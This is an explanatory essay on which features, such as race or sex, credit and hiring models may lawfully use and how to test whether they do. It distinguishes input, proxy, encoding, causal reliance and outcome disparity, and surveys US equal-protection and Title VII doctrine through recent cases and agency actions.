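# Which features a model may legitimately use, and how to verify what it uses

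## What does it mean for a model to use a feature?

A predictive model is a mathematical function that takes recorded facts about a case and estimates something unknown, such as whether a borrower will repay or a candidate suits a job. Lenders, employers and insurers build these models from records of past cases and use the estimates to make decisions. A feature is any property of a case that a model's estimate could depend on, whether someone recorded it directly or it follows from other recorded facts.

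US law restricts decisions based on race, sex and certain other traits, known as protected attributes. A model built to pick up whatever predicts the outcome may pick these up too, and critics then say that it "uses race". This claim can mean at least five different things, each requiring its own evidence, and one can be true of a model while another is false. Knowing what happens between the input and the decision helps to distinguish these meanings.

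### From inputs to a decision

Suppose a lender keeps a table with one row per past loan and one column per feature, such as income, existing debt or missed payments. A final column, y, records the outcome, 1 for default and 0 for repayment. A training algorithm searches for a function r that turns a row of features, x, into a number close to y. The least-squares method does this by minimizing the sum of (r(x) − y)² over all past loans. *Classification*, a chapter of Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan's textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning*, explains that the ideal function is the risk score, r(x) = P(Y = 1 | X = x), which is the share of people with exactly those features who go on to default. The lender can't look these shares up in the table, because the number of possible rows grows exponentially with the number of columns and most combinations never occur in the data, so the algorithm has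 to approximate them.

The decision is a simple final step in which the lender picks a threshold and approves everyone whose score falls below it. If a default and a wrongly refused loan cost the same, the threshold should be one half; if defaults cost more, it should be lower. This procedure doesn't depend on why a column predicts default. A column gets weight if it reduces the error on past loans, and race can do that as well as income can.

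These scores are often rough. Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, audited a US online platform that approves and prices personal loans without human intervention. They trained their own model on the platform's features, leaving out race and gender. It scored a randomly chosen defaulter higher than a randomly chosen repayer about two-thirds of the time, compared with half the time for random guessing.

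A résumé has no columns, but a language model, which is a large neural network trained to predict the next piece of a text, can process it. The employer's software gives the model the résumé and a question, such as whether to interview the candidate, and treats the continuation as the answer. The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and replaces each with a long list of numbers. It then transforms these lists in a series of steps called layers, mixing in information at each token from the tokens before it. The intermediate numbers are the model's activations, which it computes anew for each input using weights that were fixed in training and are the same for every résumé. The model uses the activations at the last token to compute a score for every token that could come next.

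In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) turned those scores into a loan decision. They gave Gemma-3-12B-IT, a Google model with 48 layers, mortgage applications written as text and allowed only two answers, "A" for approval and "B" for denial. An application was approved if A scored higher than B, and the gap between the scores measured the model's confidence. Résumé screening works the same way with "yes" and "no". A credit model also has activations if it is a neural network, but Coots and colleagues built theirs from decision trees, so it has none in this sense.

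### Five claims in one sentence

The simplest reading of "the model uses race" is that race is an input. In a table, that means a column; in a résumé, it means the text states the candidate's race, as in the candidate profiles generated for *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (2026). Anyone with the feature list can check this. Stanford MS&E 125's course text, *Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, describes that check as the easiest to do and the hardest to defend. A model can give no weight to a listed column, and the rest of the data can still reveal a trait that isn't listed.

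A critic may instead mean that the other inputs reveal race. Names do this on a résumé, and the hiring experiment in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) relies on it by using the candidate's name to signal both race and gender. Weak clues also add up. The textbook's example is a visit to Pinterest, which had a small correlation with being female when the book was written. One visit reveals almost nothing about a person, but a browsing history full of similar clues can be enough to infer their sex. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2025) measures this by training a second model to predict the protected attribute from the remaining inputs and checking how well it does. The result describes only the data, so two lenders with the same table would get the same figure even if one of them ignored every revealing column.

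A particular model encodes race if someone who saw only its activations, the intermediate numbers it computes, could recover the applicant's race from them, fully or in part. Researchers test for this by training a small classifier to predict race from the activations or, as Tripathy and Buckmann did, by subtracting the average activations for one group of names from those for the other. Both methods show what information is present at some stage of the computation, but later stages may discard it.

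Reliance is causal. A model relies on race if changing race, with everything else held fixed, changes the decision. Tschantz (2022), in *What is Proxy Discrimination?*, uses the statistical distinction between conditioning on a property and intervening on it. Conditioning selects people who already have the property, and who usually differ from others in further ways, while intervening sets the property and leaves the rest alone. Reliance concerns the result of an intervention. With a table, the researcher edits one cell. A résumé is harder, because a new name may also suggest a different age or social class, while the school and address stay the same. A deeper difficulty is that a person of another race might have grown up somewhere else and attended another school. Partly for such reasons, *Understanding United States anti-discrimination law*, another chapter of the textbook, warns that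 tests that flip an attribute in this way are brittle.

Finally, the critic may mean only that decisions differ by race on average, such as when the lender approves a smaller share of Black applicants than of white ones. This is conditioning, and measuring it requires each applicant's race but no access to the model. US law bars lenders from collecting race for loans other than mortgages, so Coots and colleagues used probabilities of each applicant's race that the platform had estimated from surnames and addresses. According to *The Fair Lending Model* (2026), many companies adopted this method after a federal regulator indicated that they could. Measuring average differences therefore often depends on being able to infer race from other data.

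An average can also hide considerable reliance on a feature. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) measured how much more often language models answered "yes" to male than to female candidates. For GPT-3.5-turbo, an older OpenAI model, the gap was 1.92 percentage points in favour of men. The man did better in 1,750 pairs of résumés, and the woman did better in 827. The decision differed within all 2,577 of these pairs, but the gap reflects only the difference between the two counts, which is 923.

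### One town, five models

An invented example shows how some of the five claims can be true while others are false. A town has two zip codes, North and South, and 200 people apply for a loan, 100 of them white and 100 Black. Of the white applicants, 80 live in North and 20 in South. Of the Black applicants, 20 live in North and 80 in South. Within each group and each zip code, half the applicants have a high income. Someone guessing an applicant's race would be right 80% of the time using zip code, but only 50% of the time using income, which is no better than chance.

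The lender tries out five small neural networks:

- The income model receives race, zip code and income, puts zero weight on the first two from the start, and approves high incomes.
- The zip-code model receives zip code and income, and approves everyone in North.
- The idle model receives zip code and income, carries the zip code along as an intermediate number, gives that number no weight at the end, and approves high incomes.
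- The segregating model receives race and zip code, and approves white applicants in North and Black applicants in South.
- The race model receives race and income, and approves white applicants with high incomes.

| Model | Race is an input | Other inputs reveal race | Activations encode race | Changing race changes decisions | Approval rates, white and Black |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | Yes | Yes | No | No | 50% and 50% |
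| Zip-code | No | Yes | Yes | No | 80% and 20% |
| Idle | No | Yes | Yes | No | 50% and 50% |
| Segregating | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 80% and 80% |
| Race | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | 50% and 0% |

The zip-code model causes the most argument in practice. The gap between the two groups is enormous, yet changing one applicant's race while keeping the address fixed has no effect, because none of the model's inputs change. Both findings are correct. The platform that Coots and colleagues audited is a similar, real case. Its model excluded race, so a regression that adjusted for every input would find no effect of race on its decisions. Even so, average returns differed by race, and not in the direction people might expect. Loans to Black borrowers earned the lender 7.7% a year, against 8.3% to 8.8% for white, Hispanic and Asian borrowers, a sign that Black borrowers paid relatively little for the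 risk they carried.

An auditor who looked only at approval rates would pass the segregating model, which approves both groups at the same rate but decides every application by race. An auditor who could predict race from the idle model's internals with 80% accuracy might fail it, although none of its decisions depend on race. Gemma was close to the idle model in Tripathy and Buckmann's standard test. Its activations for Black and white names grew further apart from layer to layer, but approval rates stayed at 27.13% and 27.27%, and changing the name altered 22 of 1,500 decisions.

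Some combinations in the table cannot occur. If race is not an input and the other inputs carry no information about it, approval rates can differ by race only by chance, because the model computes its decisions from the inputs alone. Similarly, changing an applicant's race cannot change a neural network's decision without first changing its activations. But finding information about race in the data or activations shows only that the model could rely on it, and a further test is needed to show that it does. Outside the invented town, most of the table's yes-or-no answers become matters of degree.

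### May the model use it, and does it?

The applicable legal rule determines which of the five claims matters. Protected attributes vary by field. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which governs employment, covers race, colour, religion, sex and national origin. For lending, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 adds age, marital status and the receipt of public assistance. Government bodies must also meet constitutional tests, which are stricter for some traits than for others.

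Disparate treatment means treating someone differently because of a protected attribute. Courts usually ask what the decision-maker would have done if the attribute had been different and everything else the same, which is close to asking whether the decision relied on the attribute. The segregating model is a clear instance, whether or not its approval rates are equal. Disparate impact means that a neutral practice burdens a protected group more than others, and a claim starts from average differences like those of the zip-code model. The difference alone does not make the practice unlawful, because the decision-maker can answer that the practice serves a business need. European law uses the terms direct and indirect discrimination. The disparate-impact doctrine is in dispute in US credit. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, dropped it from its rules in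 2026, and civil-rights and community groups sued in October, as Rouzer reported in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026).

The current credit rule, the CFPB's *§ 1002.6 Rules concerning evaluation of applications*, lets a creditor consider almost any information "so long as the information is not used to discriminate". Applying that clause requires answering the normative question of which uses amount to discrimination, which is for legislators, courts and moral argument, and the factual question of whether a given model makes such a use, which is for measurement and experiment. Tschantz addresses the factual question by studying associations, causes and effects, and leaves it to others to say which attributes should be off limits.

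Whether a model uses a feature and whether it may use it are separate questions. The zip-code model's rule is one line long, so everybody knows exactly what it does, but people can still disagree about whether a lender may follow it. With a language model that screens résumés, the harder question is usually what the model does. Few would dispute that an employer may not reject a candidate for being Black, but nobody can tell whether the model does so by looking at its twelve billion weights.

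## When may a government treat people differently?

Governments routinely treat people differently. They tax high earners at higher rates, refuse driving licences to children and pay benefits to some applicants and not others. In the US, the main constitutional limit on this is the Equal Protection Clause of the Fourteenth Amendment, which forbids a state to "deny to any person within its jurisdiction the equal protection of the laws". The Supreme Court holds the federal government to the same rule through the Fifth Amendment. Private lenders and employers are mainly subject to statutes instead. A state agency that uses a model to choose which benefit claims to investigate must satisfy the clause, whoever built the model.

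### The four steps

The Congressional Research Service's *Constitutional Equal Protection Analysis* (2026), a flowchart by lawyers who advise Congress, lays out the steps judges follow to apply the Equal Protection Clause. They first look for a classification, a distinction that singles out some people for a burden or a benefit. Recording race in the census doesn't count, since nobody gains or loses by it. The judges then pick a level of scrutiny based on the trait behind the distinction. Finally, they test the government's aim and how closely the distinction fits that aim.

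| Level of scrutiny | Distinctions | Aim | Fit | Who must persuade the court |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | Race and colour; sometimes national origin, ancestry or citizenship | Compelling | Narrowly tailored | The government |
| Intermediate | Sex; birth outside marriage | Important | Substantially related | The government |
| Rational basis | Most others, such as income, disability or veteran status | Legitimate | Rationally related | The challenger |

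The two stricter levels are together called heightened scrutiny. They cover fewer traits than the statutes do. Age, for example, is a protected attribute in lending, but a state needs only a rational basis to distinguish by age. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Supreme Court had not decided as of April 2026 whether sexual orientation or gender identity belongs in the middle row.

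The choice of level usually decides the case. Under strict scrutiny the government nearly always loses, and under rational-basis review it nearly always wins.

### Any conceivable reason

In *Lindsley v. Natural Carbonic Gas Co.* (1911), the Supreme Court summed up the lenient test in four rules, which Chan Robles' online legal commentary *Equal Protection* quotes in full. A legislature has wide discretion to classify. A classification with some reasonable basis survives even if it lacks "mathematical nicety" or leads to some inequality. If a judge can conceive of any facts that would justify the law, the judge must assume those facts existed. The challenger must show that the law is essentially arbitrary.

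Together, the last two rules are harsh on challengers. To win, a challenger must disprove the government's stated reason and every other reason somebody might think of.

The U.S. Supreme Court applied this broadly in *FCC v. Beach Communications* (1993). Congress required cable television systems to obtain a local franchise but exempted those that served only buildings under common ownership and used no public right-of-way. Operators who ran wires between separately owned buildings sued. A lower court could not imagine a reason for the distinction and told the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to provide one. The FCC replied that it knew of none, apart from what one of the judges had already suggested.

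The Supreme Court upheld the law anyway, on two grounds that Congress might have had in mind. A single owner could bargain with the cable operator for all the tenants, so the tenants needed less protection. And where each building had its own owner, the first operator to put a dish on one roof could connect the building next door for the cost of a few feet of cable, undercut its rivals and gain a monopoly. Whether Congress had thought of either ground was "constitutionally irrelevant". The assumptions could be mistaken, provided that they were arguable. Justice Stevens, who agreed with the result for different reasons, complained that such a test was "tantamount to no review at all".

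Weeks later, in *Heller v. Doe* (1993), the Court added that a state "has no obligation to produce evidence" for its classification. Kentucky required a lower standard of proof to commit people with intellectual disabilities to an institution than to commit people with mental illness. The Court accepted that intellectual disability might be easier to diagnose, without requiring the state to prove it.

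Evidence that a law won't achieve its goal may not defeat it either. A state court found that a Minnesota classification would not achieve its goal. As Chan Robles recounts, the Supreme Court replied that the question was whether the legislature "could rationally have decided" that it would. A feature that predicts nothing can therefore pass rational-basis review if a legislator might reasonably have believed it was predictive.

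Judges defer in this way because every law has to draw lines, and voters can remove legislators who draw them badly. The second reason is weaker for a model that an agency bought from a vendor, since no legislator voted on its weights. But courts apply the same test to administrative decisions.

The test also allows a great deal of error. *The Equal Protection of the Laws* (1949), an article by Joseph Tussman and Jacobus tenBroek, gives the standard account of this error. It compares the people a law burdens with the people who cause the harm the law is meant to prevent. A law is over-inclusive if it burdens people who don't cause that harm, like a predictive model's false positives, and under-inclusive if it spares people who do, like the model's false negatives.

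Suppose that 100 of 10,000 benefit claims are fraudulent, and that an agency investigates 1,000 claims and catches 60 of the fraudulent ones. It has burdened 940 honest claimants and missed 40 dishonest ones. But 6% of the claims it investigated were fraudulent, against 0.4% of the rest, and a court would easily find this way of selecting claims rational. In *Massachusetts Board of Retirement v. Murgia* (1976), the Supreme Court let a state retire its uniformed police officers at 50, although the officer who sued was in excellent health. Age predicted fitness well enough, and the state didn't have to examine each officer.

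### Laws that failed the lenient test

A few laws have still failed. Congress once denied food stamps to households with any unrelated members. In *Department of Agriculture v. Moreno* (1973), the Supreme Court found that this restriction had nothing to do with nutrition, and cited legislative history about keeping "hippies" out of the programme. The Court held that a bare desire to harm an unpopular group is not a legitimate aim. The government also argued that such households were more prone to fraud. The Court answered that other provisions already dealt with fraud, and that people who wanted to cheat could rearrange their households to qualify, while the poorest could not afford to.

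The city of Cleburne, Texas, refused a permit for a group home for 13 people with intellectual disabilities. It cited the neighbours' fears, a school across the street, the risk of flooding and the number of residents. In *City of Cleburne v. Cleburne Living Center* (1985), the Court declined to raise the level of scrutiny for disability, but it checked the city's reasons against what the city allowed elsewhere. Nursing homes and fraternity houses could flood or become crowded just as easily, yet they needed no such permit, so the Court inferred that the refusal rested on prejudice.

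*Romer v. Evans* (1996) concerned a voter-approved amendment to Colorado's constitution that barred every state and local measure protecting gay people from discrimination. The state said it wanted to respect landlords' and employers' freedom of association and save resources for fighting other kinds of discrimination. The Court thought the amendment went so far beyond these reasons that only hostility toward gay people could explain it.

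In all these cases the law singled out an unpopular group, and the judges looked behind the reasons given for it, although under *Beach* they were not supposed to. Someone challenging a model would struggle to make the same argument. Training gives a feature weight because it helps predict the outcome, and a feature such as a past address or the number of missed appointments rarely suggests hostility to anyone. A challenge is more likely to succeed if it questions the motives of the officials who chose what the model should predict.

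### How close a fit is close enough?

Statistics matter under intermediate scrutiny, and the U.S. Supreme Court justices argued about them most openly in *Craig v. Boren* (1976). Oklahoma let women buy weak beer (3.2% alcohol) at 18 but made men wait until 21. The state defended the law as a road safety measure and produced arrest figures. According to the majority, police had arrested 2% of men aged 18 to 20 for driving under the influence, and 0.18% of women that age. The Court accepted that road safety was an important aim and called the difference "not trivial in a statistical sense", but it struck the law down because a "correlation of 2%" was an "unduly tenuous 'fit'".

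The opinion's footnotes suggest that the 2% is too high. They list 427 arrests of young men and 24 of young women for driving under the influence, a ratio of about 18 to 1, whereas the ratio of 2% to 0.18% is about 11 to 1. The percentages make sense only if they also include arrests for drunkenness, 966 of young men and 102 of young women, which need not have involved a car. The totals are then 1,393 and 126, or 2% and 0.18% of populations of about 70,000 each. With populations of that size, the arrest rates for driving under the influence alone were nearer 0.6% and 0.03%.

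The majority used "correlation" to mean the share of the burdened group who did what the state feared, which it put at 2%. On its figures, 98 of every 100 young men who couldn't buy beer had no such arrest. The statistical correlation coefficient, calculated from the Court's rates with equal numbers of men and women, is about 0.09.

Justice Rehnquist, dissenting, thought this was the wrong quantity. He considered a classification rational if the behaviour is sufficiently more common in the group the law burdens than in the group it spares, and here the rate was many times higher. A training algorithm similarly gives weight to sex if outcomes differ by sex, even when the outcome is rare in both groups. The correction to the arrest figures helps both sides, since it reduces the share of offenders among young men and increases the contrast with young women.

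When an outcome is rare, almost any single trait will fail the majority's measure, however strong the contrast between groups. But the majority also had reasons to distrust the contrast in arrest rates. Arrests depend on the police, who, it suggested, might arrest a reckless young man but escort a young woman home. A roadside survey in Oklahoma City, which measured behaviour more directly, found that 14.6% of male drivers under 20 and 11.5% of female drivers under 20 had blood alcohol above a low threshold. In the survey, young men were about 1.3 times as likely as young women to have been drinking, whereas a model trained on the arrests would have learned a figure of 11 times.

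The law fit its aim poorly for other reasons too. The state itself classed 3.2% beer as "nonintoxicating", and the law banned selling it to young men but not their drinking it, so a girlfriend could buy it for them.

The majority also objected that proving things about groups by statistics is in tension with the philosophy behind equal protection, a problem that better data would not have solved. The Court cited a national study in which 25.3% of white adolescents were moderate-to-heavy or heavy drinkers, compared with 15.2% of Black adolescents. If statistics alone could justify a law, a state could use race to decide who may buy beer.

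A sex-based rule is even harder to defend when the government can directly measure what sex stands in for. Alabama required only husbands to pay alimony and defended the rule by treating sex as a proxy for need. In a passage of *Orr v. Orr* (1979) that Oregon State University's *Equal Protection* reprints, the Supreme Court pointed out that Alabama already held hearings on each couple's finances, so it had no reason to infer need from sex. By the same reasoning, an agency whose files contain an applicant's income would find it hard to defend a model that used sex to estimate it. Some sex-based rules survive intermediate scrutiny, though. In 1981 the Court upheld a California law that punished only men for sex with under-age girls. In an extract that the University of Central Florida publishes, the justices describe the law as an extra deterrent against teenage pregnancy.

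### When does a rule turn on race or sex?

Courts applying strict scrutiny say little about accuracy. In *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), or *SFFA*, the Supreme Court struck down two universities' practice of counting race in some applicants' favour. Harvard is private, but it takes federal money, and the statute attached to that money imposes the constitutional standard. The universities wanted to train future leaders and expose students to diverse views. The Court replied that nobody could measure whether they had succeeded, and that their racial categories were crude, with one label for everyone from South Asia to East Asia. It also reasoned that when places are limited, favouring some applicants disadvantages others.

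The Court left one exception, under which a university may credit an applicant who writes about overcoming racial discrimination, as long as the credit is for courage and not for race. A language model that scores essays could follow this rule only if it responded to evidence of courage and ignored the applicant's race, even when the same sentences revealed both. Checking this would require an experiment that separates the model's reliance on courage from its reliance on race.

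The U.S. Supreme Court accepts few reasons for a government to treat people differently by race. Before *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), it had recognized two compelling interests: avoiding imminent danger in prisons, such as a race riot, and remedying specific past violations of the law. In *Callais* it added compliance with the Voting Rights Act of 1965, but read the Act narrowly. Louisiana had drawn a second majority-Black congressional district because a federal judge had found that its previous map probably broke the Act. The Court held, six to three, that the Act had not required the new district, so the state had no compelling reason to use race. The Court has not recognized more accurate prediction as a compelling interest, so a state that defended a model's use of race on that ground would be asking for a new exception.

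It can be hard to tell whether a rule uses a trait at all. Tennessee banned puberty blockers and hormones as treatments for gender dysphoria in minors, the distress of a mismatch between sex and gender identity, but allowed minors to take the same drugs for other conditions. The challengers in *United States v. Skrmetti* (2025) argued that the law distinguished by sex, because a teenage boy could get testosterone for delayed puberty but a teenager recorded as female at birth could not get it to live as a boy.

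The majority answered that the law distinguished by age and by medical use. The law would still forbid the drug if the second teenager's sex were different but the diagnosis were the same, and it would allow the drug for a permitted diagnosis whatever the patient's sex. The Court therefore applied rational-basis review, and Tennessee won, again by six to three. The dissenters thought the law plainly classified by sex, because a doctor could not apply it without knowing the patient's sex.

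Both sides imagined changing the patient's sex, but they disagreed about what else should stay the same. The previous section described this problem with flipping an attribute, and here it determined the level of scrutiny.

### Neutral rules and the question of purpose

Most rules don't mention race or sex, yet many affect groups unequally. In *Washington v. Davis* (1976), Black applicants to the police in Washington, D.C., failed a verbal test far more often than white applicants. The Supreme Court held that unequal effects alone do not violate the Constitution and that challengers must show a discriminatory purpose behind the rule. *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979) concerned a Massachusetts law that put veterans ahead of everyone else for state jobs, at a time when over 98% of the state's veterans were men. The Court held that it was not enough for legislators to know the law would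 hurt women; they had to have acted "because of" that harm, not merely "in spite of" it. The Court also wrote that the Constitution "guarantees equal laws, not equal results", a line that the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel quotes in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026).

Officials rarely admit to a discriminatory purpose. *Village of Arlington Heights v. Metropolitan Housing Development Corp.* (1977), a dispute over a Chicago suburb's refusal to rezone land for integrated housing, lists circumstantial evidence that judges may consider: how unequal the effects are, the history of the decision, the events leading up to it, departures from normal procedure, and what officials said at the time. Challengers need only show that race was a motivating factor, not the main one. The government can still win by showing that it would have made the same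 decision had it not considered race.

A trained model fits this scheme badly. Suppose an agency's model gives heavy weight to zip code, and zip code tracks race. The training algorithm has no attitude toward the people this harms. The developer may never have looked at race. The official who approved the model may have seen the racial gap and accepted it, but under *Feeney* that is awareness, not purpose. Hardly anyone involved has done anything that *Arlington Heights* was designed to detect, unless someone chose the model's target or inputs with race in mind.

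One response is to treat the model like the text of a law instead of looking for a state of mind. A statute that applies to "men under 21" classifies by sex whatever its drafters intended, and one could argue that a function whose output changes with race also classifies by race. This argument is strongest when race is an input, because the model then resembles a statute that mentions race. If the model reconstructs race from other inputs, a court could still call the rule neutral and require proof of a discriminatory purpose.

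Judges could also infer purpose from the alternatives that officials rejected. In *Callais*, the justices described a district map as the output of an algorithm whose parameters are the state's criteria, such as compact districts or safe seats for incumbents. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Redistricting* (2026) explains that the justices would strongly infer a racial motive if the state's own criteria yielded maps with majority-minority districts and the state rejected those maps without a valid reason. A challenger to a model could try a similar argument by showing that the agency had two equally accurate models and could give no reason for choosing the one with the larger racial gap. But *Callais* interpreted a statute, and it is uncertain whether the argument would carry over.

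That argument would be hard to win anyway. Under *Callais*, a state may draw districts to favour a party, and in much of the South party correlates closely with race. Challengers must separate the effects of party and race, and they lose if either could explain the map. Justice Kagan objected in dissent that a state would now "need do nothing more than announce a partisan gerrymander". An agency using a model could likewise attribute its decisions to a lawful feature that correlates with race.

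Five weeks later, in *Allen v. Milligan* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court suspended a ruling against Alabama's electoral map. After an 11-day trial, a lower court had found that the state intentionally diluted Black votes when it adopted a map with one majority-Black district, despite an order to create a second district in which Black voters could elect their preferred candidate. The Supreme Court held that the judges had not presumed the legislature's good faith, and that the challengers' alternative map did not do "just as well" on all of the state's goals, which included keeping the Gulf Coast together and not pitting incumbents against each other. The order is provisional, but it indicates how much the Court expects of an alternative. An alternative model might have to match the agency's choice on accuracy, cost, speed and every other lawful goal.

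### If the town made the loans

The five models from the previous section would fare very differently if the invented town itself were the lender. Courts would apply rational-basis review to the income model and the idle model, and both would pass easily. Both contain information about race, but that information doesn't help or hurt any applicant.

The zip-code model would probably pass too, despite its wide racial gap in approvals. Zip code is not a suspect trait, and a judge could easily think of reasons to prefer one district, such as steadier property values. Rejected applicants would have to prove that the town chose zip code because of its racial effect. The race model would fail strict scrutiny. The segregating model would almost certainly fail it too, even though it approves both groups equally often. In *Loving v. Virginia* (1967), the Supreme Court rejected the defence that a ban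 on interracial marriage punished both races equally.

Almost any feature that predicts the outcome can therefore survive rational-basis review, so proof that a government's model relies on income or missed appointments does little to help a challenger. Proof that it relies on race or sex helps more because it can move the case into a stricter row of the table, where the government has to justify itself with evidence.

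Courts have not settled how much a trained model must rely on race before strict scrutiny applies. In Tripathy and Buckmann's test, the applicant's name changed a few of the mortgage decisions, though nobody had designed the model to use it that way. The Office of Legal Counsel reads *Callais* to mean that strict scrutiny applies whenever race "played a role" in a government decision, which could cover even those few. A judge who started from *Davis* would first ask whether anybody had intended race to play a role.

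## What must employers, lenders and insurers show?

Statutes, rather than the Equal Protection Clause, mainly govern private employers, lenders and insurers that use models. Title VII, the most developed of these statutes, covers employers with at least 15 workers. It is stricter than the Constitution in two ways. Statistical accuracy is no defence for treating men and women differently, and a neutral practice can be unlawful even if nobody meant to discriminate. The federal government has been trying to narrow the rule on neutral practices since 2025, so what an employer must show now depends partly on who brings the case.

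### Accurate but unlawful

Title VII forbids an employer to reject or mistreat anyone "because of" a protected attribute. In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), the Supreme Court read those words as a but-for test, under which something is a cause if changing it alone would change the outcome. Employers had dismissed two men for being gay and one woman for being transgender. The Court imagined two equally good employees, a man and a woman, who are both attracted to men. An employer who dismisses only the man has dismissed him partly for his sex. His orientation is a cause too, but an event can have several but-for causes, and one unlawful cause is enough. Justice Alito, dissenting, would have held orientation fixed and compared the gay man with a lesbian, so that changing the employee's sex would not change the outcome.

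The majority also rejected two defences that the user of a model might try. The first is that the employer treats gay men and lesbians alike, but dismissing both doubles the wrong. The second is that the employer doesn't know which trait an applicant has. The Court imagined an application form with a single box to tick for anyone who is Black or Catholic. An employer who rejects everybody who ticks it breaks the law without learning any applicant's race or religion. A neural network could contain something like that box, an unnamed intermediate number that blends several traits.

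The but-for test applies to each decision separately. In Tripathy and Buckmann's mortgage test, changing the applicant's name altered 22 decisions. If these had been hiring decisions, race would have been a but-for cause of all 22, provided the names signalled only race. A rejected applicant would still have to show that hers was one of them and persuade a judge that unintended reliance on race counts as disparate treatment, which courts have not settled.

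Since 1991 a plaintiff has had the easier option of showing that the trait was "a motivating factor" in the decision. If the employer then proves it would have made the same decision anyway, it avoids damages but has still broken the law.

In *City of Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978), the Supreme Court held that an employer could not require women to pay more into a pension fund than men, even though the prediction behind the difference was accurate. Women live longer on average and so collect more years of pension, and the department had made them contribute 14.84% more. Nobody disputed the mortality tables, but the Court ruled that Title VII protects individuals, and many women die younger than the average man. It rejected the department's argument that it was distinguishing by longevity rather than sex, because sex was the only factor the department had used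 to predict longevity. The Court also refused to accept the extra cost of women's pensions as a defence.

*Craig v. Boren* left open the possibility that a closer statistical fit might save a state's sex-based rule, but *Manhart* rules out that defense for employers. The Los Angeles department violated the law by giving weight to sex because it helped predict an outcome, and a training algorithm gives weight to sex for the same reason. An employer therefore cannot excuse the weight by showing that it improves predictions. Under a narrow exception, the Office of Legal Counsel notes, an employer may insist on a particular religion, sex or national origin where the normal operation of the business reasonably requires it, but never on a particular race.

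These protections also cover members of majority groups. Marlean Ames, a heterosexual woman who worked for Ohio's youth services department, said she lost a promotion and then her existing position to gay colleagues. Lower courts rejected her claim because they required majority-group plaintiffs to provide extra evidence that their employer was unusual in discriminating against the majority. In *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025), the Supreme Court unanimously ended that requirement. If a résumé screener marks applicants down for their race or sex, a white man has the same claim as a Black woman.

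### Duke Power's diploma

The law on neutral practices began with *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). The North Carolina company required a high-school diploma or a passing score on a general intelligence test for its better jobs. Employees without diplomas were already doing those jobs satisfactorily. In the 1960 census, 34% of the state's white men had finished high school, compared with 12% of its Black men. The lower courts found no intent to discriminate. The Supreme Court accepted that finding but still ruled against the company, holding that Congress had aimed at the consequences of employment practices, including "built-in headwinds" that hold one group back and have no significant relation to performance.

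The Civil Rights Act of 1991 added a version of this rule to Title VII. A claim that reaches trial has three steps.

The plaintiff must first show that a particular practice causes a disparate impact. In *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989), the Supreme Court held that it wasn't enough to show that most of a company's salmon cannery workers were nonwhite and most of its other employees were white. The 1991 Act kept this requirement but added an exception. If the parts of a decision process cannot be separated for analysis, the whole process counts as one practice. A neural network that takes in a résumé and outputs "yes" or "no" seems a natural candidate for this exception.

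Agencies have used a rule of thumb to judge the size of the gap. It comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the agency that enforces Title VII, adopted with three other federal bodies in 1978. Under this rule, a group's selection rate is a warning sign if it is less than four-fifths of the highest group's rate. An employer that chose interviewees with the zip-code model from the invented town would select 20% of Black applicants and 80% of white applicants, a ratio of one quarter.

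The employer must then demonstrate that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity". Title VII doesn't define these words. The Guidelines accept three kinds of study as proof. A criterion study correlates scores with some measure of performance at work. A content study shows that the test samples the job itself, as a typing test does for a typist. A construct study shows that the test measures a trait the job requires. An employer that trains a model to predict sales figures and tests it on new staff has done something close to a criterion study. Developers train general-purpose language models mainly to predict text, so such a model's answer to "Should we interview this person?" needs separate evidence.

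If the employer succeeds, the plaintiff can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt another practice that would work equally well with less disparate impact.

### A lower bar for necessity

In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which directs federal agencies to remove disparate impact from their guidance, rules and enforcement. In the order, as quoted in a Justice Department press release, he objects that the doctrine creates "a near insurmountable presumption" of discrimination wherever outcomes differ. In February 2026 the EEOC's chair, Andrea Lucas, asked the Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on law, whether Title VII's disparate-impact provisions were constitutional as the EEOC applied them. On 9 June the Office answered that they were not.

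The Office argues that nearly every job requirement affects some protected group more than another, so an employer who can be liable for that effect alone will be tempted to adjust its results by race. New Haven did this when it discarded a promotion exam on which white firefighters had done best. The Office also argues that because the Constitution forbids the government to discriminate by race, the government may not pressure private employers to do so. To avoid finding the statute unconstitutional, the Office reads it as a way to detect hidden intent, under which an unequal effect matters only when the circumstances suggest that somebody probably wanted it. The Supreme Court had just read the Voting Rights Act in a similar way in *Louisiana v. Callais*.

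On this basis the Office makes three corrections to the EEOC's approach. The most important is to the employer's defence, which the Office says requires only that a practice be "rational, convenient, or helpful" for a valid business purpose. It cites *McCulloch v. Maryland* (1819), in which the Supreme Court said that "necessary" often means no more than useful. The Office presumes that aptitude tests, criminal background checks, SAT scores and high-school diplomas are job-related, and it would find liability only for a practice with "no plausible job-relatedness". It also declares the Guidelines' validation rules unlawful, objecting that they list 34 essential items of documentation for a criterion study alone.

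The correction on causation requires plaintiffs to allege, from the start of the case, facts showing that the practice itself produced the gap, rather than outside factors or the employer's other practices. How much difference this makes depends on which factors count as outside. An employer using the zip-code model could argue that residential segregation caused the gap in its interviews. A plaintiff could answer that there would have been no gap if the employer had selected by income.

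The last correction is that the plaintiff must prove that another practice would have less impact and serve the employer equally well, including on cost. If the alternative's cost or effectiveness is reasonably debatable, the employer wins. The Office reasons that turning down an improvement looks suspicious if it is free but not if it is expensive.

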